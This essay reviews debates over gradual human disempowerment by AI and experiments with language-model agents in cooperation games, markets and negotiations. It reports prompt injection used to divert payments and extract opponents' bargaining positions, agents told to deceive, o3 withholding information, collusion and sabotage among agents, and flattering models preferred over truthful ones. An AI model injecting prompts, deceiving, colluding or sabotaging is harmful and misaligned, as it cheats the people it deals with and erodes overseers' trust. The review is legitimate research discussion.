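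Kulveit's favourite illustration is the British monarchy. The tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that collected customs duties in the thirteenth century. Originally, the king had a large say in those duties and could spend the proceeds. The authority still collects money in the king's name, but he no longer has much to do with it. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud said he feared that humans would become a "useless head of state" of a machine economy they didn't understand. He admitted that he has no decisive argument that they couldn't keep collecting a small income from it forever.

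A commenter on Davidson's post objects that kings lost their power through force or the fear of it, not gradual drift. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament. His son James II was deposed after defying it, and his replacement accepted narrower powers. The French executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up most of their remaining power without a fight, but they knew what had happened to the others. The commenter thinks the equivalent would be AIs taking over some countries by force while the rest surrendered, which is much closer to an ordinary AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

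The objection is mostly right about the decisive moments, although slower changes had made them possible. For example, kings needed money and legitimacy that Parliament could supply. Neither side spells out what this history implies about advice. Charles and James knew that Parliament wanted their powers and tried hard to keep them, so it isn't obvious that better information would have saved them. But the people who defeated them wanted power for themselves. If the AIs don't want power, as Kulveit's argument allows, it is less clear who would take power from leaders as Parliament did from the kings.

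The same commenter offers Kulveit a better parallel. Many of the best writers in eighteenth-century France were commoners. The court read Voltaire even though he attacked it, and some aristocrats came to believe him. AI writers could likewise persuade people to hand over power, especially since, as Kulveit argues, culture shapes what people want. But the commenter thinks Voltaire had an audience at court partly because no equally witty writer defended the aristocracy. With AI, people who wanted to keep humans in charge could produce material about as entertaining as the other side's, even with 1% of the funding.

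### Selling the future for power today

A leader could follow excellent advice and still lose control later. In another comment on Davidson's post, one of the paper's co-authors imagines someone who agrees to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let their AI take over their domain and do as it pleases. If some people accept such bargains, others have to match them or lose their influence before the hundred years are up.

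If a leader values each year of control 5% less than the year before, all the years after the first hundred make up only 0.6% of what permanent control is worth to her. She would give up those later years for anything that made the first hundred more than about 0.6% better. If she discounted the future by 1% a year, she would want an improvement of about 58%. A truthful adviser that served her interests as she saw them would recommend the trade at the 5% rate.

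Davidson thinks this story still involves misalignment, because the leader could hand her domain to an AI that represented her. The co-author answers that such an AI may perform much worse than a less safe one. If so, competitors may knowingly use the less safe AI even when they could build the safer one.

Davidson also expects people to become more cautious once they can look forward to very long and comfortable lives. He doubts that most would accept an extra 1% risk of catastrophe for a 5% gain in relative status. This is plausible for ordinary people, but those who reach the top of states and companies may be unusually willing to take risks for status. His point that a gradual process leaves time to respond is less reassuring here, since distant losses are the easiest to accept in exchange for status now.

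### Davidson's case against himself

Davidson then tries to make the strongest case for the view he rejects. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs of states, and hundreds of firms that adapt AI for customers. The AIs don't seek power, but they are somewhat misaligned. People who use them gain an advantage over others, but the AIs divert most of the resources to their own worthless projects.

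People adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing. Some decide that AIs deserve to inherit the world, and others stop caring about anything more than twenty years away. They prefer AIs that play down the danger, and they treat warnings as insults. People who see the danger clearly are less eager to start AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Hundreds of officials and executives would have to act together to stop this, but they don't expect to die, they distrust each other, and any system they used to verify compliance would itself have to be verified.

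He finds this coherent but unlikely on such a scale. He expects fewer people to hold power, and he thinks radical cultural change often requires an older generation to die, which people might no longer do. A co-author replies that old people usually lose their influence long before they die, as they leave work and lose touch. The paper, the co-author adds, predicts a similar loss of influence for nearly everyone. Mass contact with AIs could also change a culture quickly, as mass immigration can.

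Davidson next supposes that researchers have solved alignment completely. Companies can make truthful AI, but they stop offering it because it embarrasses them and customers prefer flattery. Eventually the companies' own executives and employees use the flattering version too. States choose AIs that endorse their motives for competing. A few people still find honest advice, but they own less than 1% of the world's wealth and lose every vote.

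He calls these replies more convincing than he had expected. Still, customers will insist on accurate answers wherever they can check them, and he thinks that accuracy might carry over to other subjects. Employees would have strong reasons to want the truth, and a company could keep an honest model for internal use. He concludes that the threat is real but not large.

His defence is weakest for the long-range forecasts that matter most here. A company finds out within minutes whether its AI's code runs, but nobody can check a prediction about who will hold power in thirty years until it is too late to use it. Duvenaud expects people to sometimes notice that AIs are biased but rely on them anyway, as they do with Wikipedia, because most will have no better source. A leader could therefore feel well informed while relying on a biased adviser.

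### The premises that divide them

Some of the disagreement is over what "aligned" means. Kulveit says his argument doesn't require misalignment if an aligned AI is one that does roughly what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He agrees that it would fail if "aligned" meant carrying out what all humanity would want after ideal reflection. Davidson answers that even under the weaker definition he would be much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI, so a shared definition doesn't end the dispute.

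They also need different assumptions about how much power a group loses by keeping humans in charge. One of Greenblatt's opponents proposes a model in which two teams compete and only the more powerful one survives the week. Team A tells its AI to maximise the team's power. Team B does the same but insists that its humans stay in charge, so it loses. Greenblatt asks why only one team can survive. He also thinks an aligned AI could compete just as hard for team B and leave the humans to decide how to use the proceeds. He estimates that feeding everyone would cost about 1% of the world economy today, so keeping the humans alive would be a small expense.

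Greenblatt accepts that caution could put team B at a large disadvantage if alignment is unsolved. He supposes that team B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead. Without a delay, it wins half the time. If it spends a month on safety, it wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which happens one time in three. If the safety work succeeds half the time, team B wins with a safe AI one time in six. He regards this as a one-time disadvantage.

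His opponent expects the loss to recur, and even a small loss can be ruinous if it recurs for long enough. If the teams start equal and can coexist, but team B grows 1% less each week because its humans stay in charge, team B will have 37% of their combined resources after one year and about 7% after five. A single 1% loss could be harmless, since it would leave team B with almost half.

Davidson and Greenblatt's argument therefore works only if keeping humans in control is a small or temporary disadvantage and officeholders can change what their institutions' AIs do. Leaders must also want to hear unwelcome advice about the distant future and care enough to act on it. The paper's argument requires at least one of these conditions to fail for nearly everyone who still has power, since otherwise a few humans would stay in charge.

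Duvenaud says whether those few could also stop competing with each other depends on what he calls the tax for coordinating, meaning how much the parties must give up to avoid the trap. If the tax is high, he thinks people might knowingly walk into the trap. Davidson expects it to be low because the parties are few and AI will help them, but neither has measured it.

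## Experiments with AI agents in shared-resource and public-goods games

Researchers can put AI agents into small games that pose a dilemma similar to the one rival heads of government face, and count how often the agents cooperate. If greater capability were enough to solve collective action problems, more capable models should cooperate more often.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a version of the public-goods game, a common test of cooperation, in which four players each start with 100 points. A player can keep the points or put them into a project, which doubles them and divides the result equally among all four. If everyone contributes, each player ends up with 200, and if nobody does, each stays at 100. But a contribution of 100 returns only 50 to the player who makes it, so each player is 50 points better off not contributing,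 whatever the others do. If one player keeps their points while the other three contribute, that player ends up with 250 and the contributors with 150 each.

An agent might contribute anyway because its training made it generous, because it calculates that contributing now will earn it more in later rounds, or because a rule penalises free-riding. The cause matters under competition, because users have good reason to keep an agent that cooperates at a profit but little reason to keep a generous one that loses them money.

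### Fishing and giving in 2024

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model share a lake holding 100 tons of fish. Every month each agent privately chooses its catch, and then the agents talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, so the group can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. Splitting 50 tons equally every month for a year would give each agent 120 tons, compared with 20 tons if they emptied the lake in the first month.

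Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models on the lake and on two equivalent problems, a shared pasture and a polluted river, running each problem five times per model. Most models never lasted the full twelve months. GPT-4o did best, lasting in 8 of its 15 runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 7. When the researchers added a newcomer whose only goal was its own profit, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 53% to 33%.

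Stronger models cooperated more in GovSim, but the weaker ones seem to have failed as much from poor arithmetic as from a lack of restraint. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch without any group discussion, even the best chose a sustainable amount no more than 30% of the time. Agents that could talk did better, mostly because they agreed on limits. Reminding agents what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount made the resource last four months longer on average. The researchers present this as a form of moral reasoning, "What if everybody does that?", but the reminder also told the agents what the sustainable amount was.

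In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied whether agents could develop cooperative habits. Twelve agents met in changing pairs, where one agent could give some of its resources to the other, which received double the amount. The same two agents never met again, so giving benefited the giver only if other agents noticed and rewarded it. After each game, new agents replaced the poorer half and wrote their strategies after reading those of the survivors.

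Over ten such generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous on average, GPT-4o agents became less so, and Gemini 1.5 Flash agents changed little. Vallinder and Hughes ran each model only five times, and two of the five Claude groups also failed to become more generous. Those two started with average donations of 44% and 47%, while the other three started at 50% or more. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but they suggest that the same model can end up with either outcome depending on how generous its agents happen to be at the start. Letting agents pay to punish others helped the Claude groups but made the Gemini groups poorer, because the Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters.

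### Models that work through the problem

In the 2025 results, however, reasoning models, which are trained to work through intermediate steps before answering, cooperated less than other language models. Li and Shirado ran 100 trials of their public-goods game with each of several models. GPT-4o contributed in 96 trials, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in only 20. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed in all 100, and its reasoning version in only 2. When the researchers made GPT-4o work through fifteen steps first, it contributed only a third of the time.

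Not every model fit this pattern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed 99 times without extended reasoning and 93 times with it, while DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, contributed only 23 times. Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback makes models generous and that reasoning techniques, some of which come from programs built to win at poker, make them treat others as opponents. A simpler explanation is that contributing loses 50 points in a single round, which a model will find if it calculates the payoffs.

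Free-riding may not be a defect for a self-interested person choosing an AI delegate, because a delegate aligned with that person should keep the points unless contributing brings some later benefit. The 2025 results therefore support the earlier worry that AI delegates might free-ride more reliably than their owners would.

But selfishness lowered a group's earnings when the game was repeated. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 agents. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them, and GPT-4o contributed less often as the rounds went on. Li and Shirado hadn't told the agents that the game would repeat, so o1 may have treated each round as the last. An agent that knew it would meet the same partners again might have behaved differently.

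Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave agents a longer game and a way to enforce cooperation. Seven agents received 20 tokens each in each of fifteen rounds, and a common project multiplied contributions by 1.6. With all seven in one group, an agent got back only 23% of each token it contributed. Each round, the agents chose between a group without sanctions and one whose members could reward or punish each other. A reward moved one token from the giver to the receiver. A punishment took one token from the punisher and three from the target.

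Llama-3.3-70B, which isn't a reasoning model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about the same as people in an earlier experiment (18.3). The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. The models preferred rewards, whereas people had relied mostly on punishment. On its highest reasoning setting, o3-mini earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. Agents can waste the gains from cooperation on policing it, though the o3-mini figure comes from a single run.

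### Code that the other side can read

Earlier theory showed that programs can cooperate even in a single round if each can read the other's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can understand such programs. They showed models 239 programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings.

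An accuracy of 88% could be high enough to be useful. In the example of two AI developers, suppose B's software pauses only if it predicts that A's program will pause, and its predictions are right 88% of the time. If A's program pauses, A gets 3 in 88% of cases and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2.64. If it races, A gets 1 in 88% of cases and 4 otherwise, for an average of 1.36. Pausing is better for A as long as B's software is right more than two thirds of the time. However, the test programs came from a public library, and a rival could write one specifically to mislead the software reading it.

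Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play games against each other. Each copy saw its opponent's previous program before writing its next one. Some copies were told to maximise their score honestly, others to deceive where it helped, and others simply to maximise their score. The deceivers did not do much better than their opponents. In simulations where successful types spread, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over in the prisoner's dilemma. In a more complicated game, where players collect coins on a grid, the plain score-maximisers took over.

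The programs relied less on reading their opponent's code than the theory would suggest. They inspected it most in the first round and much less afterwards, when they could respond to the opponent's past behaviour instead.

### Adding rules to the game

The most informative comparison so far is *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, in four games for two or three players. Every agent was instructed to maximise its own points. Without added rules, the newer models nearly always chose the selfish option, whether or not they were reasoning models. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, still cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The cooperation seen in earlier models therefore looks like a temporary result of how they were trained.

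Tewolde and colleagues then added four rules, each of which could in theory make full cooperation stable among selfish players. In one version, the same players met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round each time. In another, partners changed but could see each other's past behaviour. A third let agents delegate their decision to a mediator whose plan everyone could read beforehand, such as cooperating if all players delegate and acting selfishly otherwise. A fourth let agents sign contracts that automatically moved points between them depending on what they did. In Li and Shirado's four-player game, a contract that took 51 points from any player who kept their money would be enough to make contributing the better choice.

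The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved, averaged over all four games. The last column shows the result of a simulation in which higher-earning models gradually replace lower-earning ones.

| Rule added to the game | Share of possible gain | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| none | 7% | 2% |
| changing partners, with a long record of past behaviour | 23% | – |
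| changing partners, with a short record | 32% | – |
| repeated play with the same partners | 59% | 99% |
| mediator | 70% | 100% |
| contract | 80% | 100% |

The simulation doesn't work for changing partners, so those cells are empty. The averages are also rough, with a standard error of 14 percentage points for repeated play.

The last column shows how competition affected cooperation. With no added rule, competition drove out the more generous models and left everyone slightly worse off. With repeated play, a mediator, or contracts, competition drove out the models that cooperated badly. This fits Millidge's argument that competition can favour cooperation if the parties deal with each other repeatedly and remember who cheated. The results also suggest that users who switch to whichever agent earns most could help spread cooperation if the right rules are already in place.

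The agents did not need to be given a detailed agreement. Each proposed its own mediator or contract, and then they all voted. One well-designed proposal was often enough, and agents accepted most of the winning contracts. This is good evidence that AI can make agreements easier to draft and reach. But the experimenters' software enforced every contract, and no agent could escape by refusing to pay or leaving the country. Enforcement was therefore built into the experiment, whereas Krier leaves it to the state and rival governments have to solve it for themselves.

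The 59% for repeated play is the better figure for optimists to cite, because repeated play needs no enforcer. It applies to a few parties who keep meeting, such as Davidson's few dozen leaders. Cooperation was much weaker among strangers who knew only each other's records. Oddly, agents cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, and they cooperated even less when the record was longer. Vallinder and Hughes, by contrast, had found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated less when they shortened the record.

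Capability did help agents use the rules. With a mediator available, both versions of Gemini 3 Flash achieved more than 85% of the possible gain, while GPT-4o achieved 24%, partly because it often failed to delegate. But skill at using contracts can also shift gains from one party to another. Gemini without reasoning earned 114% of what full cooperation would have given it, and Claude earned 56%. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Claude's figure is very imprecise, but the gap is what we would expect if some people's AI agents bargained harder than others'.

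### Help that costs nothing

Incentives can't explain every failure to cooperate. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested agents with no conflict of interest. Ten copies of the same model each had tasks that required information held by the others. Sending information carried no penalty, the sender kept a copy, and all ten agents had instructions to maximise the group's total revenue.

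Eight models achieved from 6% to 79% of what perfect play would have produced. OpenAI's o3 reached 17%, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. A model's general ability was almost uncorrelated with its score, although eight models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. o3 reached 95% when software answered every request, so it could do the tasks. It reached 15% when software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them. The researchers conclude that o3 withheld information even though it gained nothing from it.

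That is probably right for o3, but the method has a weakness. The automated requests may have changed o3-mini's behaviour. It answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game, yet its score fell from 50% to 17% when software made the requests.

A small bonus for sharing helped the models that withheld information, and explicit instructions roughly doubled the output of models that had trouble with the task itself. An organisation that runs all its own agents could easily adopt either of these modest remedies, but rivals would first have to agree on who pays the bonus.

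### How far the games carry over

GPT-4o appears in most of these experiments, and its behaviour varies widely between them. It managed the fishery better than any other model and contributed almost every time in Li and Shirado's game. In Vallinder and Hughes's donor game it became steadily stingier, and in the public-goods game of Tewolde and colleagues it free-rode about 80% of the time. The prompts probably explain part of this variation, since Li and Shirado gave their agents no goal, while Tewolde and colleagues told theirs to maximise their own points.

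Llama 3 is similarly hard to classify. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as exploitative in the prisoner's dilemma unless its opponent always cooperates, but the closely related Llama-3.3-70B was the most generous model that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested. A result from one game is therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves in general. Comparisons within a single experiment, such as those in the table, are more trustworthy because the instructions stay the same.

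Models may also recognise the games. Textbooks have discussed the prisoner's dilemma for decades, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is one reason their models did best in it. A model trained on text about rewarding cooperation and punishing cheats may apply that lesson in the game but fail to recognise that a dispute over computer chips has the same structure. Hiding the names in the code, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did, removes only the most obvious clues.

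The main limitation of these experiments is that nobody loses anything when an agent loses points. A real delegate would have a principal who might overrule it, order it to bluff, or break the contract once the other side had paid. The experiments also leave out two of the main difficulties in bargaining theory, large groups and private information. The groups had at most twelve members, far fewer than Krier's 10,000 residents. In Tewolde and colleagues' games, every agent knew exactly what each outcome was worth to the others, so a model writing a contract never had to find out whether another agent was exaggerating.

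## Experiments with AI agents that negotiate for people or mediate between them

Delegates that trade for real people have less information than the agents in those games. They have to find a partner, guess what the partner would accept and settle on terms. A delegate can be very good at this without adding to the total gain. Suppose a seller would accept $40 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $80, so any sale creates a $40 gain. At a price of $50, the seller gains $10 and the buyer gains $30. If a more skilled agent for the seller raises the price to $70, it only moves $20 from the buyer to the seller. If it insists on $90, there is no sale and the whole $40 gain is lost.

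*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a paper on agents that bargain with a company's suppliers, also distinguishes between creating, transferring and destroying value. It measures the agents against perfectly rational bargainers, not people. This standard is fair because even perfect bargainers would miss some worthwhile deals when they don't know each other's valuations. AI has to create value to solve collective action problems. Mainly transferring value to whoever has the better agent would fit the view that competition will continue.

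### Barter, money and a central exchange

Alex Imas and Rohit Krishnan, who write about the economics of AI, tested whether agents could trade without money. Each agent started with one good, wanted a different one, and could take one action per round. Small groups bartered successfully, but with 8 to 12 agents the success rate fell below 50%.

Barter is hard because two people rarely want exactly what the other has. Suppose Ann has apples and wants chickens, Ben has chickens and wants a toothbrush, and Cal has a toothbrush and wants apples. At first, no swap would give both parties what they want. Ann has to take Cal's toothbrush, which she doesn't want, and then trade it for Ben's chickens. If twelve agents form a ring like this, they need at least eleven swaps, and agents have to accept an unwanted good ten times in order to pass it on.

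Imas and Krishnan then tried three remedies. A central planner improved the results only slightly, even though it knew what every agent had and wanted. Letting agents issue IOUs produced a few more trades but didn't work for larger groups. Finally, the researchers gave the agents money and an exchange where they could post bids and offers. Every agent then got what it wanted, and the work grew only in proportion to the number of agents.

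The total gain clearly rose here, since each success meant an agent got the good it wanted. But the exchange also removed most of the bargaining. In the run with eight agents, for example, prices never moved. Imas and Krishnan add that a real exchange would have problems that theirs did not, such as too few traders or several currencies.

The planner's poor result reflects the limits of the models more than the limits of planning. A short conventional program with the same information could tell each agent whom to give its good to, without any swaps. More capable models might therefore do much better as planners, and perhaps at barter too.

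The agents' failure to use IOUs as money is stronger evidence against the idea that ordinary use of capable assistants will be enough to produce agreements. In discussion, the agents recognised that this would be sensible, yet they never did it. In the games run by Tewolde and colleagues, agents wrote good contracts once the experimenters had supplied software to enforce them. The two results suggest that agents can make good use of an institution before they can build one. Imas and Krishnan conclude that people will have to set up identity checks, payment systems, reputation systems and marketplaces for agents.

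Anthropic describes a similar weakness in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, sending a clear request and getting back a clear result. They have more trouble dealing with each other as lasting peers with their own goals and no obvious hierarchy, as agents representing rival companies would have to do. Anthropic's experiments with groups of its Claude agents produced coordination failures, collusion and sabotage.

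### Shopping among 300 simulated businesses

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a larger market at Microsoft, with up to 100 agents acting for customers and 300 for businesses. All the data were invented. The customers wanted Mexican food or building work, and one might ask for two dishes and a restaurant with parking. The customer's agent searched for businesses, questioned their agents, received offers and paid.

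An order was worth twice its average price to the customer, but only if it met every requirement. If the dishes cost $20 on average, a customer who paid $18 at a suitable restaurant gained $22. A customer who needed parking and paid $16 at a restaurant without it lost $16.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the software gave each agent the three best-matching businesses. The leading models did worse when agents had to search for themselves, but they still beat a simple rule that picked the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignored amenities. So talking to the businesses' agents helped customers find what they needed.

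Customers gained less when their agents had more options. As the list of search results grew from three to a hundred, customers' gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. Bansal and colleagues think this may come from the limits of current agents combined with the design of the experimental market. If so, better agents could overcome it. For now, the result weakens the expectation that AI will help people by widening their choice of trading partners.

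The agents also strongly tended to accept the first offer they received. Depending on the model and the market, they chose it 60% to 100% of the time, and they almost never chose the third. A restaurant would therefore gain more from answering quickly than from cooking better or charging less. But if every restaurant bought a faster system, the order of replies would stay the same and they would all have paid for nothing, much like equal rivals in a Tullock contest. Agents that favor the first offer can thus create a new collective action problem among the businesses that serve them.

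Some businesses in the experiment cheated by inventing awards, warning of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or using prompt injection (hiding commands in text that an AI will read). Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, prompt injection often diverted every payment to the business that used it.

Bansal and colleagues measured only customers' gains, which mix new value with transfers from restaurants. If an agent finds a restaurant with parking that the customer would otherwise have missed, the total gain rises. If it finds the same meal for $2 less, the customer gains $2 and the restaurants lose $2 in revenue. The good results with a short list therefore show that agents can serve customers well, but not how much customers and restaurants gained in total.

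### Friendly agents, tough agents and stolen secrets

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 entrants from more than 50 countries each wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent negotiated with every other, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so only their instructions differed. The competition measured the agents' total gains separately from how they divided them.

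In one of the three scenarios, a buyer and a seller haggled over a chair, and each extra dollar for one came from the other. In the other two, a landlord negotiated with a tenant and a recruiter with a job candidate over several issues at once, so both sides could gain by trading concessions. For example, a tenant who badly wants to move in early might accept a longer lease, which the landlord values more than a later move-in date.

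Vaccaro and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.5, rate how warm and how dominant each set of instructions was. In the scenarios with several issues, warm agents created more value and earned more for themselves because they reached agreement more often. When they did reach a deal, they earned less from it than other agents did, and the deal was no more valuable in total. Dominant agents earned more from the deals they made, but those deals created less value overall.

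An agent that concedes more can earn more overall if it closes more deals. Suppose a warm agent closes 80% of its negotiations and earns 45 points per deal, while a colder one closes 60% and earns 55. The warm agent averages 36 points per negotiation and the colder one 33. If the colder agent could close 70%, it would average 38.5 and come out ahead. Owners will therefore prefer warm agents only as long as colder ones lose enough deals to offset the extra points they earn on each.

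The agent that claimed the most value in the competition used prompt injection to make its opponents reveal their bargaining positions. Its author worked for a company that sells AI negotiation systems. Whenever an opponent offered less than it had revealed it could give, the agent replied, "how am I supposed to do that?" Opponents rated negotiating with it among the worst experiences in the competition, which lowered its overall rank because the scoring counted the other side's impression. A company buying a chair once would not have this reason to care about the seller's impression.

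The owner of a robbed agent has a strong reason to buy better protection, and the agent that did best overall had such protection. Before each negotiation, it worked through its own priorities, its price limits and what the other side probably wanted. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the top 1% for creating value and the top 7% for claiming it. This is the competition's best evidence for the optimists, since AI can provide careful preparation cheaply to everyone.

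### Real goods and unequal agents

*Project Deal* (2026) reports a test that Anthropic ran in December 2025 using goods that people owned, unlike those in the marketplace and the competition. Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents then traded for a week on the office messaging system, with a budget of $100 for each person. The employees could not intervene. The agents agreed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and afterwards the employees brought in the goods and exchanged them.

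Most participants said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. This suggests the market created some value by helping people sell things they didn't want and would probably never have sold otherwise. But the participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and the company had given them the money to spend.

Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market at the same time, without real exchanges. In two of the four markets, everyone had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Anthropic didn't tell participants about the difference in models until they had completed a survey.

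The stronger model, Opus, got better terms than Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large given the median price of $12. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic describes its findings as similar to those of an earlier study, *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), in which buyers' and sellers' agents haggled over real consumer products.

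These price differences are transfers, so the extra $27 for the bike came from the buyer. If both sides had moved from Haiku to Opus, the two average effects would nearly have cancelled, raising the price by about 23 cents. This is a small example of the second claim's prediction that relative positions barely change when everyone's agents improve together.

Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. Better agents might find trades that would otherwise not happen, or they might take trades from people with worse agents. The four markets produced 782 deals in total. The official all-Opus market had 186, and the three unofficial ones averaged 199, even though two of them included Haiku agents. The weaker model therefore doesn't seem to have shrunk the market much, so Opus users probably made some of their extra deals at the expense of Haiku users, although four markets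 are too few to be sure.

The people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. Krier's argument that disloyal agents will lose their customers extends to incompetent agents only if customers notice the disadvantage. Independent ratings could help them notice, much as they do for cars and insurance.

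Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices or sales once Anthropic had controlled for the higher prices that aggressive sellers asked. This seems to conflict with an experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people wrote instructions for agents that negotiated for them. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that outcomes in that experiment varied more than when people negotiated with each other directly. The two results may be compatible, because Anthropic's participants gave brief preferences in an interview and left the rest to Claude's training, whereas people who write their own instructions can do it well or badly. If that explains the difference, some inequality between users might disappear when agents need less instruction, while inequality between models would remain.

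### How little an agent knows about its owner

In *Project Deal*, one agent bought the person it represented a snowboard identical to the one he already had. The agent had inferred his taste correctly but had no information about what he owned.

Anthropic studied this kind of ignorance more closely in *Project Swap* (2026). Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for them. They also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check how well the agents understood their tastes. For any two of these books, an agent's ranking matched its owner's 61% of the time. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, although guessing would have achieved 50%.

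Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their owners. Better bargaining could have done little to fix this. An agent that wrongly treats its owner as a fan of crime novels will bargain skilfully for a book the owner doesn't want, and both sides may record the trade as a success.

Bargaining theory and Krier's proposal both assume that an agent knows what a deal is worth to its owner. In practice, the agent may have to find this out first, and owners may not know precisely themselves. Longer interviews, or access to an owner's messages and purchases, would probably help a lot in deals over books. But in deals over a new factory or a treaty, owners would be judging situations they had never experienced, and the agent would have fewer past choices to learn from.

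When Anthropic repeated the book market dozens of times with different models and instructions, an agent's model again affected its bargaining results more than its instructions did.

### A machine that drafts common ground

A mediator works for the whole group instead of one member. The best-known test of an AI in this role is a 2024 study of the Habermas Machine by Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and other researchers at Google DeepMind. More than 5,700 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of about five, discussed divisive subjects such as immigration and the minimum wage.

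Each participant first wrote an opinion in private. A language model used all the opinions to draft several statements that the group might endorse. A second model predicted how each participant would rank the drafts, and a voting rule used these predictions to choose one. The participants then criticised the chosen statement in writing, and the system used their criticisms to produce a revised version by the same method.

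When participants compared these statements with ones written by human mediators, they preferred the machine's 56% of the time. This is a modest advantage over amateurs, since the human mediators were ordinary participants. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. The researchers found similar effects in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the British population. The system's main attraction may be its low cost, since it could serve thousands of groups at once, most of which would never hire a mediator.

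However, people give up nothing by endorsing a statement. Suppose five neighbours use the machine to divide the $1,000 cost of repairing a shared wall. A neighbour who writes that paying an equal share of $200 would be a terrible hardship may get a draft that asks them for only $120, so everyone has a reason to claim hardship. The experiment gave people no comparable reason to exaggerate, so it provides little evidence about how the machine would handle disputes over money or power.

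AI mediation could still help in some collective action problems. If two AI developers are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to pause if the other does, a joint statement in favour of pausing that both had criticised and revised might give each enough confidence that the other will pause. It would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by continuing whatever the other does.

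### Proposed tools and their misuse

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has sketched proposals for several tools that would go further than any of these experiments. It ranks them roughly by how feasible they are with current technology.

The easiest is a faster form of group mediation. An AI would briefly interview 3 to 300 people, identify where they disagree, and revise a proposal until most can accept it. The next is automated negotiation, in which each party's delegate talks to a neutral mediator and brings back a suggested deal. Forethought accepts that parties will sometimes gain by misleading the mediator, as bargaining theory predicts, and aims only to make this rarer and less rewarding.

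A third tool would settle disputes. Two companies could agree in their contract that an AI will hear any complaint, gather the relevant messages and records, and explain its ruling. Money held in escrow would then go to the winner, and a dissatisfied party could pay for a human to review the case. This could make contracts worth signing even when they are too small to justify a lawsuit. The tool suits purely digital transactions best, because current AI systems are poor at judging conflicting evidence about events in the physical world.

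Another proposal has AI assistants constantly search for people who would benefit from meeting each other, which would address the problem of finding a partner. The assistants would need to know what people privately want. Companies and governments could use that information for surveillance if it were widely visible, but criminals could use the same service to find accomplices if nobody could see it. Forethought doesn't claim to know how to resolve this trade-off.

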